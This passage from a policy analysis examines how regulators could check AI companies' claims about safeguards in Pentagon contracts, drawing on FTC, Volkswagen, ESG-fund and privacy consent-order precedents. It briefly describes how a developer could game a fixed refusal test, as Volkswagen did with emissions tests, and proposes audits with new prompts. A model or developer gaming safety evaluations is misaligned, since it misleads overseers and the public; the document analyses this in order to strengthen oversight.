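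The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in 2003 without ruling on the constitutional issue. Justice Stephen Breyer objected to the dismissal, arguing that Nike's statements mixed commercial and public-issue speech and deserved stronger protection. Nike then settled for $1.5 million, which went to a group that monitors factories. No court decided whether Nike's statements were false. California voters later restricted suits by people who, like Kasky, had suffered no loss of their own.

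Under the California court's reasoning, OpenAI's sentences about its model, cloud deployment and contract are commercial speech, because they make factual claims about what the company sells and the comparison with Anthropic reads like marketing. The passages on democracy and on relations between the government and AI labs are political opinion, so a careful plaintiff would challenge only the factual claims. Federal courts don't have to follow *Kasky*, however, and a judge who took Breyer's view might require proof that OpenAI knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. The FTC would then lose one of the main advantages of Section 5.

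OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment in a suit by the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. That suit is about ChatGPT's role, so a ruling for OpenAI wouldn't necessarily protect the company's own public statements about its models.

### Selective enforcement

The FTC ultimately answers to the same president as the Pentagon. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Congress designed the agency to be more independent, with five commissioners and no more than three from one party, as BBB National Programs' *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s* describes. In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners without accusing them of misconduct.

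Anthropic has reason to worry about how the FTC will use its power. The company warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and the FTC demanded testimony from its executives on the day it began pitching its stock to investors. Curi wrote that the administration's focus on the company appeared to confirm the warning. The timing is suspicious, especially since a federal judge had found in August that the government retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. But OpenAI received the same kind of document demand, and the reported cyberattacks would give any consumer agency a reason to investigate both companies.

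A company can't usually defeat an FTC case by showing that its competitors did the same thing. In *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958), the Supreme Court largely let the agency decide whom to pursue first. A company has a better defense if it can show that the agency is retaliating for protected speech. In August 2025, a federal judge in Washington blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, after finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. The FTC appealed. Anthropic could make a similar argument if it found evidence that its criticism of the Pentagon had prompted the testimony demands.

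For the two test claims, the greater risk is that the FTC will do nothing. To prove that OpenAI misdescribed its contract, the agency might have to show that the Pentagon insisted on weaker limits than the public believed. An administration that demanded "all lawful purposes" clauses from every AI company has little reason to want that in a public complaint. Courts almost never order an agency to bring an enforcement case, so a consumer group couldn't force the FTC to act.

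State attorneys general are less exposed to this pressure because the president can't fire them. Seven of the eight who sued in October are Republicans, so party loyalty doesn't necessarily protect OpenAI. It's less certain that any of them would challenge a company over its work for the Pentagon under a Republican administration. A Democratic attorney general would have fewer political reasons to hold back, though OpenAI would probably call that case selective too. The best answer to that charge would be a narrow case that compares one express statement with the contract clause it describes.

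## How regulators made companies prove environmental claims

Even a narrow deception case can start only after a company has made a doubtful claim, but for environmental claims, regulators have also set out in advance what proof a company needs. Shoppers can't tell by feeling a sheet whether the factory released toxic gas to make it, so they have to trust the seller, much as a ChatGPT subscriber has to trust OpenAI about a contract with the Pentagon.

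### The Green Guides

The FTC's *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2012), usually called the Green Guides, apply deception law to words such as "recyclable" and "eco-friendly". They apply the substantiation rule to every reasonable reading of a claim.

That rule is hardest to meet for general praise. According to the FTC, "eco-friendly" suggests that a product has far-reaching benefits and perhaps does no harm at all, which almost no seller could prove. Sellers should therefore qualify such claims. "Eco-friendly: made with recycled materials" is acceptable if the qualification is prominent, essentially the whole product is recycled, recycling makes it better for the environment overall, and nothing else in the advertisement misleads. Vague wording thus makes a claim harder to defend under the Green Guides, whereas in *Singh*, the securities case, it protected Cigna because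 the court treated it as puffery.

An accurate number can also mislead, as in the FTC's example of a rug labeled "50% more recycled content than before" after the maker raised the recycled share from 2 percent to 3 percent. Comparisons must also make clear what is being compared. A seller who advertises tiles with "20% more recycled content" must either say whether it means more than its own earlier tiles or more than its competitors' tiles, or be able to prove both. By that reasoning, OpenAI's claim to have "more guardrails" would need evidence that its safeguards were stricter as well as more numerous.

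A company that awards a seal to its own product has to disclose that. A company with a genuine outside certificate must still have evidence for what the certificate implies. The FTC also considers it deceptive to present a certifier as independent if industry members can veto changes to its standards. OpenAI's statement that it can "independently verify" its red lines needs a similar disclosure because, even if OpenAI is independent of the Pentagon, it would be checking its own claim.

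The FTC's rule on carbon offsets may be the most useful one for government contracts. The FTC considers it deceptive to sell offsets based on methane captured at a landfill if state law already requires the landfill to capture it, because the reduction would have happened anyway. OpenAI's February clauses had a similar weakness because they largely tied the Pentagon to laws it already had to follow. However, OpenAI could fairly claim to have gained a right to complain of a breach.

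The Green Guides are non-binding advice. The FTC said in a 2012 notice that they "are not independently enforceable", and it must prove deception under Section 5 in each case. The Guides do have some influence in court. Private plaintiffs cite them, as they did in a 2023 suit against Nike that PolitiFact's *Red light on greenwashing* mentions, and in California a company can defend itself by showing that it followed them.

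The FTC's commissioners voted 4–0 in December 2022 to seek comments on updating the Green Guides, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Seeks Public Comments on the Green Guides* (2022). Most observers expected the new version in 2024, and Katten's *What Will the New FTC Do With the Green Guides* attributes the delay mainly to the change of administration. The 2012 version was still in place in July 2026. The FTC could write similar guides for AI safeguards without waiting for Congress, but it might be slow to update them.

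### Volkswagen's "clean diesel"

For seven years, Volkswagen advertised its diesel cars in the United States as clean. Researchers exposed its emissions cheating by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, wanted to use diesels sold in America to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible. It paid engineers at West Virginia University about $69,000 to test some of these cars (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016, *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*).

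In the spring of 2013 the engineers put portable measuring equipment in a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW and drove them around California. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* reports their emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that can worsen asthma. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. In a California state laboratory, both cars were below the limit. The BMW met the limit on every road route except a hilly one, so a diesel could comply in at least some road driving.

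The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not found the problem in its routine testing. The agency and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) now investigated, and Volkswagen engineers admitted the cheating on 3 September 2015. Software in the cars detected the official test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The software fully activated the emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

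The FTC sued Volkswagen in March 2016 over the advertising. By July 2020 Volkswagen and its subsidiary Porsche had repaid consumers more than $9.5 billion, according to the *Federal Trade Commission's Final Status Report on Consumer Compensation* (2020). The orders covered more than 550,000 cars. Most owners could either return the car or have it modified, and they received compensation either way. About 86 percent of those who completed the process returned the car. The payments covered the car's full retail value, sales tax, time spent shopping for a replacement, and the extra amount people had paid for clean emissions. An independent supervisor monitored the program and checked a sample of Volkswagen's calls with customers for accuracy.

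A similar result would be hard to get for either test claim, because the FTC brought the Volkswagen case five years before the *AMG* decision, and Volkswagen's customers had bought the defective product themselves.

The testing method is more relevant to the Model claim. Volkswagen could cheat because it knew what the official test involved. If OpenAI reported refusal rates on a fixed list of prompts, it could train a model to refuse those prompts without making it refuse similar ones. Carder and colleagues suggested "surprise" or regularly updated driving tests, and a tester of AI safeguards could likewise use new prompts each time.

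### Warnings that lead to penalties

In 2022, Kohl's agreed to pay $2.5 million and Walmart $3 million for selling rayon as bamboo. According to the FTC, each had marketed at least two dozen such items since 2015, including sheets and towels. They had also advertised environmental benefits, in some cases claiming that the makers used "clean, non-toxic materials". Turning bamboo into rayon requires toxic chemicals and releases hazardous air pollutants.

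The FTC could seek penalties for a first violation because it had already ruled against similar practices and had told both retailers about those rulings. In its letters of January 2010, it explained why selling rayon as bamboo was illegal and warned of civil penalties.

The FTC would have difficulty using this approach against AI companies now. The earlier ruling can't come from a settlement, so the orders against Evolv, IntelliVision and Workado don't qualify. The agency has older rulings on unsupported claims, but a company could argue that they are too broad to have put it on notice about AI safeguards. If the FTC won one fully litigated case over a safeguard claim, it could send the decision to every other AI developer and seek penalties from any that then made the same kind of claim.

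### Safeguards that covered only part of the product

Two Australian cases are closer to the AI claims because they concerned promises to exclude certain investments, which resemble AI companies' red lines. Vanguard's Australian arm offered an "ethically conscious" bond fund and said it screened out issuers with significant business in industries such as fossil fuels. But according to the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), nobody had researched or screened about 74 percent of the fund's securities by market value. Vanguard admitted misleading investors, and in September 2024 a federal court ordered it to pay A$12.9 million.

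Ashurst's *Federal Court approves ASIC's second civil penalty of $12.9 million* reports that ASIC had asked for A$21.6 million and that the court gave Vanguard a 25 percent discount for cooperating. Vanguard said its errors were unintentional and that there were no findings of financial loss to investors, according to Professional Planner's *Vanguard fined $12.9m for poor screening of ESG fund* (2024). The penalty was still large, and the judge emphasized that the ethical screen was the fund's main selling point and that the misleading claims had helped Vanguard attract investors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has brought similar cases.

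A few weeks earlier, the pension provider Mercer had received a penalty of A$11.3 million. It had told members that its "Sustainable Plus" options excluded certain industries, but the options held shares in 15 fossil fuel companies, 15 alcohol producers and 19 gambling companies. According to ASIC, the judge blamed Mercer's lack of adequate systems to check its claims and enforce the exclusions.

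An AI company could make Vanguard's mistake by describing a classifier that screens requests without mentioning that many requests never pass through it. An investigator should therefore ask what share of the Pentagon's traffic each safeguard covers. The Mercer case suggests also asking who at the company checks that a published red line still matches what the system does. A company with no process for checking this has a weak basis for its claim, even if nobody has found a misuse.

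### Stricter rules in Europe

The European Union went further with the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024), whose rules began to apply on 27 September 2026. It adds several practices to a list that EU law bans in all circumstances. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) explains that a regulator doesn't have to show that a claim involving one of these practices was likely to affect anyone's purchase. The FTC would have to prove that likely effect, called materiality, in a similar case.

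The list now includes generic claims such as "eco-friendly", unless the seller can demonstrate officially recognized excellent performance or clearly gives specific details in the same place. For example, "climate-friendly packaging" is generic, but "100 % of energy used to produce this packaging comes from renewable sources" is specific. Companies also may not make a claim about a whole product or business that is true of only one part, or present something the law requires of every competing product as a special feature of their own.

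The directive treats promises about the future more strictly than Section 5 does, because it requires more than good intentions. For example, a company in the EU that promises to become carbon neutral needs a detailed, public plan with resources behind it. An independent expert must regularly check progress, and consumers must be able to see the findings. Regulators judge these promises case by case. By this standard, OpenAI's statement that nobody will use its technology for mass domestic surveillance would need a published plan and an outside expert to check it. OpenAI has described its controls but has not named such an expert.

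Companies that break the rules could face fines of 4 percent of the product's revenue in the country concerned and may have to run advertisements admitting what they did (Clancy, 2026, *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law*). Enforcement may be uneven at first because each country has to write the directive into its own law. In May 2026 the Commission began proceedings against 20 of the 27 member states for missing the deadline to do so (Sandrin-Deforge, 2026, *EU Commission Pushes for Transposition of the EmpCo Directive on Environmental Claims*).

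The EU planned a second law, the Green Claims Directive, to set out how companies should prove their claims and have them checked before publication. It has stalled, according to Mondaq's *The EU's new green claims regime*. *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* (Gros, 2026) reports that companies therefore face a ban on unfounded claims but have no clear way to prove the claims they want to make. A rule against unsupported claims about AI safeguards would have the same gap unless it also specified which tests or documents count as support.

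The United Kingdom's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, used to have to take a company to court or negotiate with it. In March 2024 it secured commitments about green claims from the fashion sellers ASOS, Boohoo and George at Asda, but did not fine them. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, it can now decide for itself that a company misled consumers and fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, even for a first false claim.

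### Whether strict rules make companies say less

Companies can avoid the risk of a misleading claim by saying nothing. Critics call this "greenhushing" when a company keeps quiet about real environmental work for fear of being accused of exaggeration. The worry is not new. About a month after the FTC updated its Guides in 2012, an article appeared under the title *Are the FTC Guidelines Killing Green Marketing?*

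Green marketing evidently survived. Three out of four products on the EU market carry a green claim, and more than half of those claims are vague, misleading or unfounded, according to *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, a press release from the European Environmental Bureau, a network of campaign groups. If strict rules removed mostly those, shoppers would lose little. Some businesses also want more detailed rules. A coalition of manufacturers, retailers and recyclers urged the FTC to update the Guides promptly, according to the FPA, a packaging trade group. This evidence doesn't show how many accurate claims companies would drop under the EU's new bans, which have applied for only about two months.

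An AI contractor can avoid accountability by staying silent more easily than a carmaker can. Volkswagen had to meet emissions limits whether or not it advertised clean diesel, but no comparable public standard requires an AI company to keep particular safeguards in a Pentagon contract. A strict rule on voluntary claims would therefore barely affect a silent company such as xAI. Requiring every contractor to disclose the same few facts would cover silent companies too.

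### Rewriting a safeguard claim

"Strong contractual protections" is the contract equivalent of "eco-friendly". A reader could take it to mean that the contract forbids all mass surveillance, that the company can detect violations, or that it can stop them. Under the FTC's approach, the company would need proof of each. A claim that follows the rules for green marketing might look like this, with invented details:

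> Section 4 of our signed contract forbids the Pentagon from using our models to deliberately track Americans, including with data it has bought. It does not cover information about Americans that turns up in searches for other people. The law already requires a warrant for some tracking, and our contract adds the limit on bought data. We can suspend the service if the Pentagon breaks this rule, but we see only some of its requests. A law firm we paid has compared this paragraph with the full contract.

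The first two sentences give a specific limit and its main exception instead of general praise. The third separates what the contract adds from what the law already requires, as in the landfill example. In the fourth, the company avoids Vanguard's mistake by admitting that it sees only part of the traffic, and in the last it discloses who paid for the review. Before publishing the paragraph, the company would need the signed contract, a record of which requests it can see, and the law firm's written conclusion.

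The paragraph is less reassuring than the original phrase, so a company has a commercial reason to avoid it unless a regulator insists. If the company omits one of these sentences because it can't truthfully write it, the public learns more from the omission than from the word "strong".

### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

West Virginia University's engineers needed three cars, some measuring equipment and less than $70,000 to compare diesel emissions on the road with those in the laboratory. A researcher can also buy a "bamboo" towel and have a laboratory identify the fiber. Outsiders cannot buy access to an AI model on a classified network, so they have neither test results nor results from actual use to compare.

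The engineers could also compare their results with a legal limit in grams per kilometer. AI safeguards have no agreed unit or passing score, so a tester would first have to define which requests cross a red line and decide how many of them the model must refuse.

The government's role is different too. The EPA refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels for sale until the company explained their emissions, and Volkswagen then confessed. The Pentagon could apply similar pressure by refusing to use a model until OpenAI proved its safeguards worked, but it is OpenAI's customer and asked for a model that would rarely refuse.

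## How FTC orders check privacy and security promises over time

A promise about data security describes practices inside a company that customers can't see. For example, people on a video call don't know who holds the encryption keys, and passengers in a hired car don't know which employees can look up their trips. These promises are therefore more like OpenAI's statements about the Pentagon than a bamboo towel's label is. The FTC polices them mainly through consent orders, settlements that bind a company for years and carry penalties for violations.

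### What a company agrees to

The videoconferencing company Zoom accepted a typical order in 2020, without admitting the allegations, after the FTC accused it of misleading users about security. The FTC's *Zoom Video Communications, Inc.; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2020) describes the terms, which begin with a ban on Zoom misrepresenting its privacy and security practices.

Zoom must also run a security program that includes reviewing all new software and scanning its network every quarter. An independent assessor that Zoom hires and pays examines the program at the start and then every two years. Zoom must give the assessor all material facts. Each year a senior manager certifies to the FTC that Zoom has carried out the order and has corrected or disclosed any serious failure it knows of. Zoom must also report certain data breaches, keep records of its compliance and send the FTC more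 information on request. The order lasts 20 years, the usual term.

Section 5 already forbids deception, but an order's ban on misrepresentation adds penalties that a first violation usually doesn't carry. Each breach of an order can cost up to $53,088, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). Agencies normally raise such amounts every year for inflation, but they did not in 2026 because the previous year's government shutdown had left a gap in the price data, as the Federal Maritime Commission's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2026) explains.

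The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. Privacy lawyer Megan Gray warns in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) that people often overestimate these penalties. Each day that a company keeps disobeying an order is a separate violation, so a false statement that stayed on a website for a year could cost up to about $19 million. A court might instead count each copy of a statement. In 1981 a federal appeals court treated each of nearly 18 million Reader's Digest mailings as a violation but upheld a penalty of $1.75 million, or about ten cents a mailing.

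The Justice Department normally brings penalty cases on the FTC's behalf. It has to show that a violation more likely than not occurred, but not that any customer lost money.

### Zoom's encryption and Uber's monitoring

From at least June 2016, Zoom told users that they could secure every meeting with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the participants unscramble the call. It told health care providers that its encryption made the service suitable for seeing patients online. But according to the FTC, Zoom's servers, including some in China, held keys that could have given the company access to its customers' meetings. Zoom also advertised 256-bit keys but used weaker 128-bit ones.

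Outsiders discovered this because they could run the product. In March 2020 The Intercept reported that Zoom meetings were not end-to-end encrypted, and Zoom soon conceded that it had not used the term in its commonly accepted sense. *Move Fast and Roll Your Own Crypto* (2020), from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, then found that each meeting's encryption relied on a single 128-bit key.

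The FTC judged Zoom's use of "end-to-end" by the term's ordinary meaning, even though Zoom had its own definition. OpenAI could have the same problem if its contract defines "surveillance" unusually narrowly.

The complaint against Zoom also covered a half-truth. In July 2018, Zoom described a Mac update as a fix for minor bugs. The update also installed a hidden program that bypassed a security prompt in Apple's Safari browser and stayed on the computer after users deleted Zoom. An AI company could similarly mislead people by announcing a government model's new features without mentioning that the model refuses fewer requests.

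Uber's case concerned people who were supposed to monitor access to accounts. In November 2014 the press reported that an Uber executive had suggested looking into the personal lives of journalists critical of the company, and that employees had a tool called "God View" for tracking riders. On the day the second report appeared, Uber responded that access to accounts was "closely monitored and audited by data security specialists on an ongoing basis".

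The FTC's *In the Matter of Uber Technologies, Inc.* compares this statement with what Uber did. The company built an automated monitoring system in December 2014, but did not design or staff it to keep track of thousands of workers. It stopped using the system around August 2015, and from then until May 2016 it did not follow up promptly on alerts about possible misuse. For about six months of that time, it monitored only the accounts of prominent users, such as its own executives, unless an employee reported a colleague. The statement stayed on Uber's website throughout.

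The FTC only had to compare Uber's description of its monitoring with the monitoring itself. It did not need to prove that anyone had spied on a rider after November 2014. An investigator could make the same comparison for OpenAI's statement that cleared researchers are "in the loop", and should repeat it later, because a company can describe its monitoring accurately and then let it lapse.

When Uber first settled with the FTC, in August 2017, it stressed that the complaint covered practices dating back as far as 2014 and said it had strengthened its security since then (quoted in Axios' *Uber settles with feds over charges it misled on privacy*, 2017). At the time, Uber was hiding another breach. In fall 2016, during the FTC's investigation, intruders had downloaded files with 25.6 million names and email addresses. Uber paid them $100,000 and did not tell its users or the FTC until November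 2017.

The FTC withdrew the settlement and negotiated a stricter one. The new settlement required Uber to report certain future breaches or face penalties, and to send the agency every assessment instead of only the first, but Uber still paid the FTC nothing. EPIC (2018), a privacy advocacy group, asked the FTC to also make the assessments public. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joseph Sullivan, of obstructing the FTC's investigation. An executive can therefore face worse consequences for hiding evidence than for the false claim that prompted the inquiry.

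### Google, Facebook and Twitter

Three other companies were already under orders when the FTC accused them again. Google accepted its order in 2011 over Buzz, a social network it had built into Gmail. According to the FTC, Google had used Gmail account information for Buzz after promising to ask permission for such new uses.

In early 2012, Stanford researcher Jonathan Mayer showed that Google was bypassing the Safari browser's privacy settings to place advertising cookies, small files that track people from site to site. A Google help page had told Safari users that the browser's default settings would block those cookies. Google paid $22.5 million, then the largest penalty for violating an FTC order, and denied liability. The penalty equaled about four hours of Google's revenue that year, which was about $50 billion.

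The case is encouraging more for the breadth of the order than for the size of the penalty. The false sentence was on a help page, outside Google's formal privacy policy, and had nothing to do with Buzz. It still violated the order, which banned Google from misrepresenting in any claim how much control users had over their information. A similarly broad ban on misdescribing AI safeguards would cover blog posts and executives' replies on X.

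The FTC's 2012 order against Facebook followed complaints that the company had repeatedly exposed information it had told users they could keep private. The order barred Facebook from misrepresenting how much access outside developers had to that information. Meanwhile, a personality quiz on the site was collecting data about the people who took it and their friends. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on as many as 87 million people this way. *The Guardian* reported on it in December 2015, but the scandal broke only in March 2018, when a former employee of the consultancy went public.

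In July 2019 the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion, by far the largest privacy penalty any government had imposed. The agency said Facebook's settings had let users believe only friends could see their information, when apps used by those friends could collect it too. Two of the five commissioners dissented because they thought the settlement was too weak. The payment equaled about 9 percent of Facebook's revenue for the previous year, and the company's share price rose on the day reporters learned the amount.

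In May 2023 the FTC made new accusations against Facebook, by then called Meta. It said the company had misled parents about whom children could contact through its Messenger Kids app, and had let some developers keep receiving user data after promising to cut them off. The agency proposed amending the order to bar Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18. Meta called the proposal a political stunt and challenged the FTC's power to make the change. The dispute continued after the FTC chair who started it had left, and in November 2026 a lawyer for Meta was still arguing that only a federal court, not the agency, has authority over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

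New Mexico got a bigger result from the same scandal without any earlier order. In September 2026, a jury there found that Meta had willfully lied 26 times, including about its outside investigation of app developers after Cambridge Analytica (Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*). A judge then ordered the company to pay $25 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026). That is five times what the FTC obtained for the whole country, although an appeal could reduce the amount. The verdict is also a warning to companies that answer doubts by announcing an outside review, because the announcement must be accurate too.

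Twitter came under an order in 2011 because hackers had twice taken administrative control of the service. From 2013 to 2019 it asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, but also used them to target advertising. More than 140 million people supplied them. Twitter disclosed the practice itself in October 2019 and called it inadvertent. In 2022 it paid $150 million and accepted a new 20-year order.

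In all three cases, the first order made a penalty possible but did not prevent the conduct that was penalized. More troubling, assessors do not appear to have uncovered any of the violations. A university researcher caught Google, a whistleblower and journalists exposed Cambridge Analytica, and Twitter reported itself.

### What the assessors actually checked

The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook under the 2012 order. Its first assessment found that Facebook's privacy program met or exceeded the order's requirements, according to *Will public release of privacy audits be the wave of the future*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. PwC's April 2017 report was also favorable, although Facebook had by then known about Cambridge Analytica's misuse of user data for more than a year. EPIC used FOIA to get a redacted copy of the report, and 30 of its 54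 pages described how PwC had tested Facebook's privacy practices, CPO Magazine reported. Wccftech's *FTC and PwC’s 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook* reported in 2018 that it was unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about the misuse.

Gray, who had worked at the FTC, explained how thirty pages of tests can miss a scandal of this size by testing the wrong things. FTC officials had talked about "audits", but the orders required only "assessments". Facebook and Google chose a kind of assessment called an attestation, in which managers assert that the company has certain controls and the assessor looks for evidence to support those assertions. The managers also choose the criteria, and Gray quotes a security expert who compares this to a high jumper building the bar and setting its height.

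Google's assertions amounted to seven points, including that it had a written privacy program, employees who worked on it and a process for finding risks. The assessor could confirm much of this by noting that Google had a published privacy policy, trained some of its staff and gave managers a form to fill in when a problem arose. Gray illustrates the weakness of this approach with a password rule. An assessor of this kind checks that the company has a rule requiring strong passwords, while an auditor tries to open an account with a weak one.

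An early 2015 review of Uber had the same flaw. Uber commissioned it after the "God View" reports, and no FTC order required it. The reviewers read policies, interviewed employees and concluded that Uber had a program "reasonably designed" to protect customer data. They noted that a technical audit was outside their scope. According to the FTC, Uber was storing sensitive files in readable text at the time and kept doing so until at least November 2016.

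Gray found two other gaps that matter for AI claims. The assessors evidently looked at each company's official privacy policy without listing its other public promises. An assessor who worked this way at OpenAI would check its usage policy but not its post about the Pentagon. The released version of Google's first assessment also doesn't mention the Safari violation, even though the assessment covered that period. Gray could read only redacted copies, so the full reports may have been better. But the redactions are part of the problem, because they keep anyone outside the FTC and the company from checking.

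IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* reports that PwC seemed to concede to *The New York Times* that the company under review sets the standard in such an assessment. The assessor also depends on that company for its fee and perhaps for other work. This doesn't mean that PwC was dishonest, since it could follow all its professional rules and still report that a bad program matched its description.

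Loose wording in an order can also weaken it. For a decade, Facebook let device makers such as Apple and Samsung retrieve users' personal information, sometimes including that of friends who believed they had blocked such sharing. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that Facebook defended this by citing the order's exception for "service providers". An exception for "authorized government use" in an AI order could permit most of what the order was meant to expose.

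A weak assessment can protect the company. In 2015, the FTC accused LifeLock, an identity protection firm, of violating an earlier FTC order. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented because an outside assessor had approved the company's data security, but LifeLock still paid $100 million. Gray suggests that the FTC state in its orders that obtaining an assessment is not a defense.

### Stricter orders since 2018

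The FTC had begun to correct some of this by 2017, when it accused Upromise, a college savings service, of submitting assessments that were too narrow. The settlement gave the agency the right to approve the next assessment's scope, design and assessor in advance.

A defeat in court then forced the FTC to write more precise orders. It had ordered LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, to set up a "reasonably designed" data security program, but in June 2018 a federal appeals court struck down the order as unenforceably vague. *FTC Brings Clarity To Its Data Security Enforcement Orders*, a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, says the FTC has since given companies clearer instructions. According to PubKGroup's *FTC Points to Three Key Changes*, the head of the agency's consumer protection bureau said in 2020 that the new orders were more specific, made assessors back up their conclusions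 with evidence, and gave senior executives more responsibility.

The 2019 Facebook settlement set the strictest checks. The assessor must independently gather facts, take samples and run tests, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor, who also reports every quarter to a committee of independent directors. Mark Zuckerberg must personally certify compliance, and a false certification could expose him to civil or criminal penalties. The company must also review the privacy risks of each new product before launching it.

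The best public evidence that this works better comes from the FTC's 2023 accusations. The agency said the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy program that together posed substantial risks to the public. PwC had reported no such problems in 2017. The public version of the accusations hid many of the details and Meta disputed the FTC's case, so an outsider can't judge how serious the gaps were. Still, the assessor told the FTC about problems before a newspaper did, which is an important difference. Meta says it has spent more than $8 billion on privacy since 2019, but that figure doesn't show whether users' data is safer.

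Closer supervision by the agency has risks too. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X, the company accused FTC staff of pressing its assessor, Ernst & Young, to reach a negative conclusion. It cited testimony from a partner at the firm who said he had felt such pressure. Ernst & Young gave up the job. X asked a federal court to end the order, and a judge refused in November 2023. An assessor's findings will be easier to attack if the assessor fears the agency, though one who answers only to the company may miss violations. Requiring assessors to record each test and its result, so that someone else can repeat it, would help with both problems.

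### The case for consent orders

Two FTC commissioners criticized the Zoom settlement. Rohit Chopra objected that it didn't require Zoom to pay any money, offer refunds to small businesses or notify users, and that it made no finding of fault. He doubted that the settlement would change how Zoom operated, because the company had already made similar commitments to New York's attorney general. Rebecca Slaughter pointed out that the order required a security program but no privacy program, although people want encryption because they value their privacy.

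The three commissioners in the majority replied that the settlement protected hundreds of millions of users immediately, whereas Chopra's additional demands would probably have meant years in court with an uncertain result. Their argument is reasonable when a misleading claim is still affecting people. Chopra is also right about notice, which is inexpensive. If OpenAI had misdescribed its Pentagon contract, a correction sent to ChatGPT users would help them more than a security manual they would never see.

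The repeat cases against Google, Facebook and Twitter may also make orders look less effective than they are. The FTC had brought hundreds of privacy actions by 2018, and these three companies are among the largest and most closely watched in the world. The public usually doesn't hear about it when an employee stops a bad decision because of an order.

In one such incident that became public, Musk wanted to give an outside writer full access to Twitter's internal systems in late 2022. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, told Congress in 2024 that long-serving security employees had stepped in and given the writer more limited access, because full access might have exposed users' private data in violation of the order. Khan had a reason to tell this story, since she was defending the agency's investigation of Twitter. But it shows how an order can help an engineer who wants to refuse an instruction,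 which could matter at an AI company with an impatient military customer.

Orders also give the FTC information that would otherwise be hard to get. A company under an order must keep documents that call its compliance into question and answer the agency's relevant questions within ten days. Gray points out that the FTC could use these powers to check compliance itself whenever an assessment looks superficial. These powers may be more useful to a small agency than the assessment.

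### An order covering the two test claims

The FTC could adapt the usual parts of its orders to either test claim, though no existing order fits either one exactly. The table shows what each part might require of OpenAI.

| Part of the order | Model claim | Surveillance claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on misrepresentation | No false statements about how a government model's safeguards differ from those of the public model | No false statements about what a contract forbids or how much of the customer's use OpenAI can see |
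| Required program | Test each model for red-line requests before delivery and log every change to its refusals and filters | Have a named lawyer compare public statements with the full contract before publication and after each amendment |
| Assessor's work | Give the delivered and public models the same new requests and compare the answers | Read the signed contract, then plant examples of misuse to see whether OpenAI's staff notice them |
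| Records | Test results, filter settings and any customer request for fewer refusals | Signed texts, warnings from lawyers or safety staff, and what happened after each alert |
| Reports to the FTC | Delivery of a model that refuses fewer red-line requests than OpenAI has told the public | Any amendment that weakens a published limit, and any suspected breach |

The assessor should start from a list of every public statement OpenAI has made about its government work. This would close the gap that Gray found in the Google and Facebook assessments. For the Surveillance claim, the order should also define the main term in ordinary language, and the definition should cover searches of data that the Pentagon has bought. Otherwise the company and its assessor could both apply a narrow definition from the contract and report that the company had complied.

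The assessor could check much of the Model claim without a security clearance if OpenAI kept a copy of the delivered model on its own systems. The Surveillance claim is harder to check because an FTC order would bind OpenAI but not the Pentagon. The assessor could establish what the contract forbids and whether OpenAI's monitoring works, but not what analysts do where OpenAI can't see. An honest assessor would report how much OpenAI can't see, and the ban on misrepresentation would then prohibit OpenAI from telling the public that it could verify everything.

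A 20-year order also has to remain useful as the technology changes. The LabMD decision pushes the FTC toward exact instructions, but a list of required filters from 2026 might be useless by 2028. The order could instead specify an outcome, such as a maximum difference in refusals between two models, and let the assessor update the tests. The FTC can reopen an order when conditions change, but its attempt to do so with Meta has already taken more than three years.

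The public should also be able to read the results. Facebook's 2012 order required the company to send its later assessments to the FTC only on request, and outsiders had to file FOIA requests to get redacted copies. An AI order could require a short public summary of what the assessor tested, what share of the Pentagon's traffic the safeguards covered, and which published claims the evidence didn't support. The coverage figure might have to be approximate for security reasons.

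To impose any of these terms, the FTC first has to win a case or persuade the company to settle. A claim that merely seems doubtful isn't enough, and OpenAI has little reason to accept 20 years of supervision over a blog post that nobody has proved false. The agency's current investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic is a more realistic route. If it ends in a settlement over how either company described its safeguards, the FTC could write the ban on misrepresentation to cover safeguards for every customer, including the government. A later false statement about a Pentagon contract would then violate the order, just as Google's help page about Safari violated an order that arose from Buzz.

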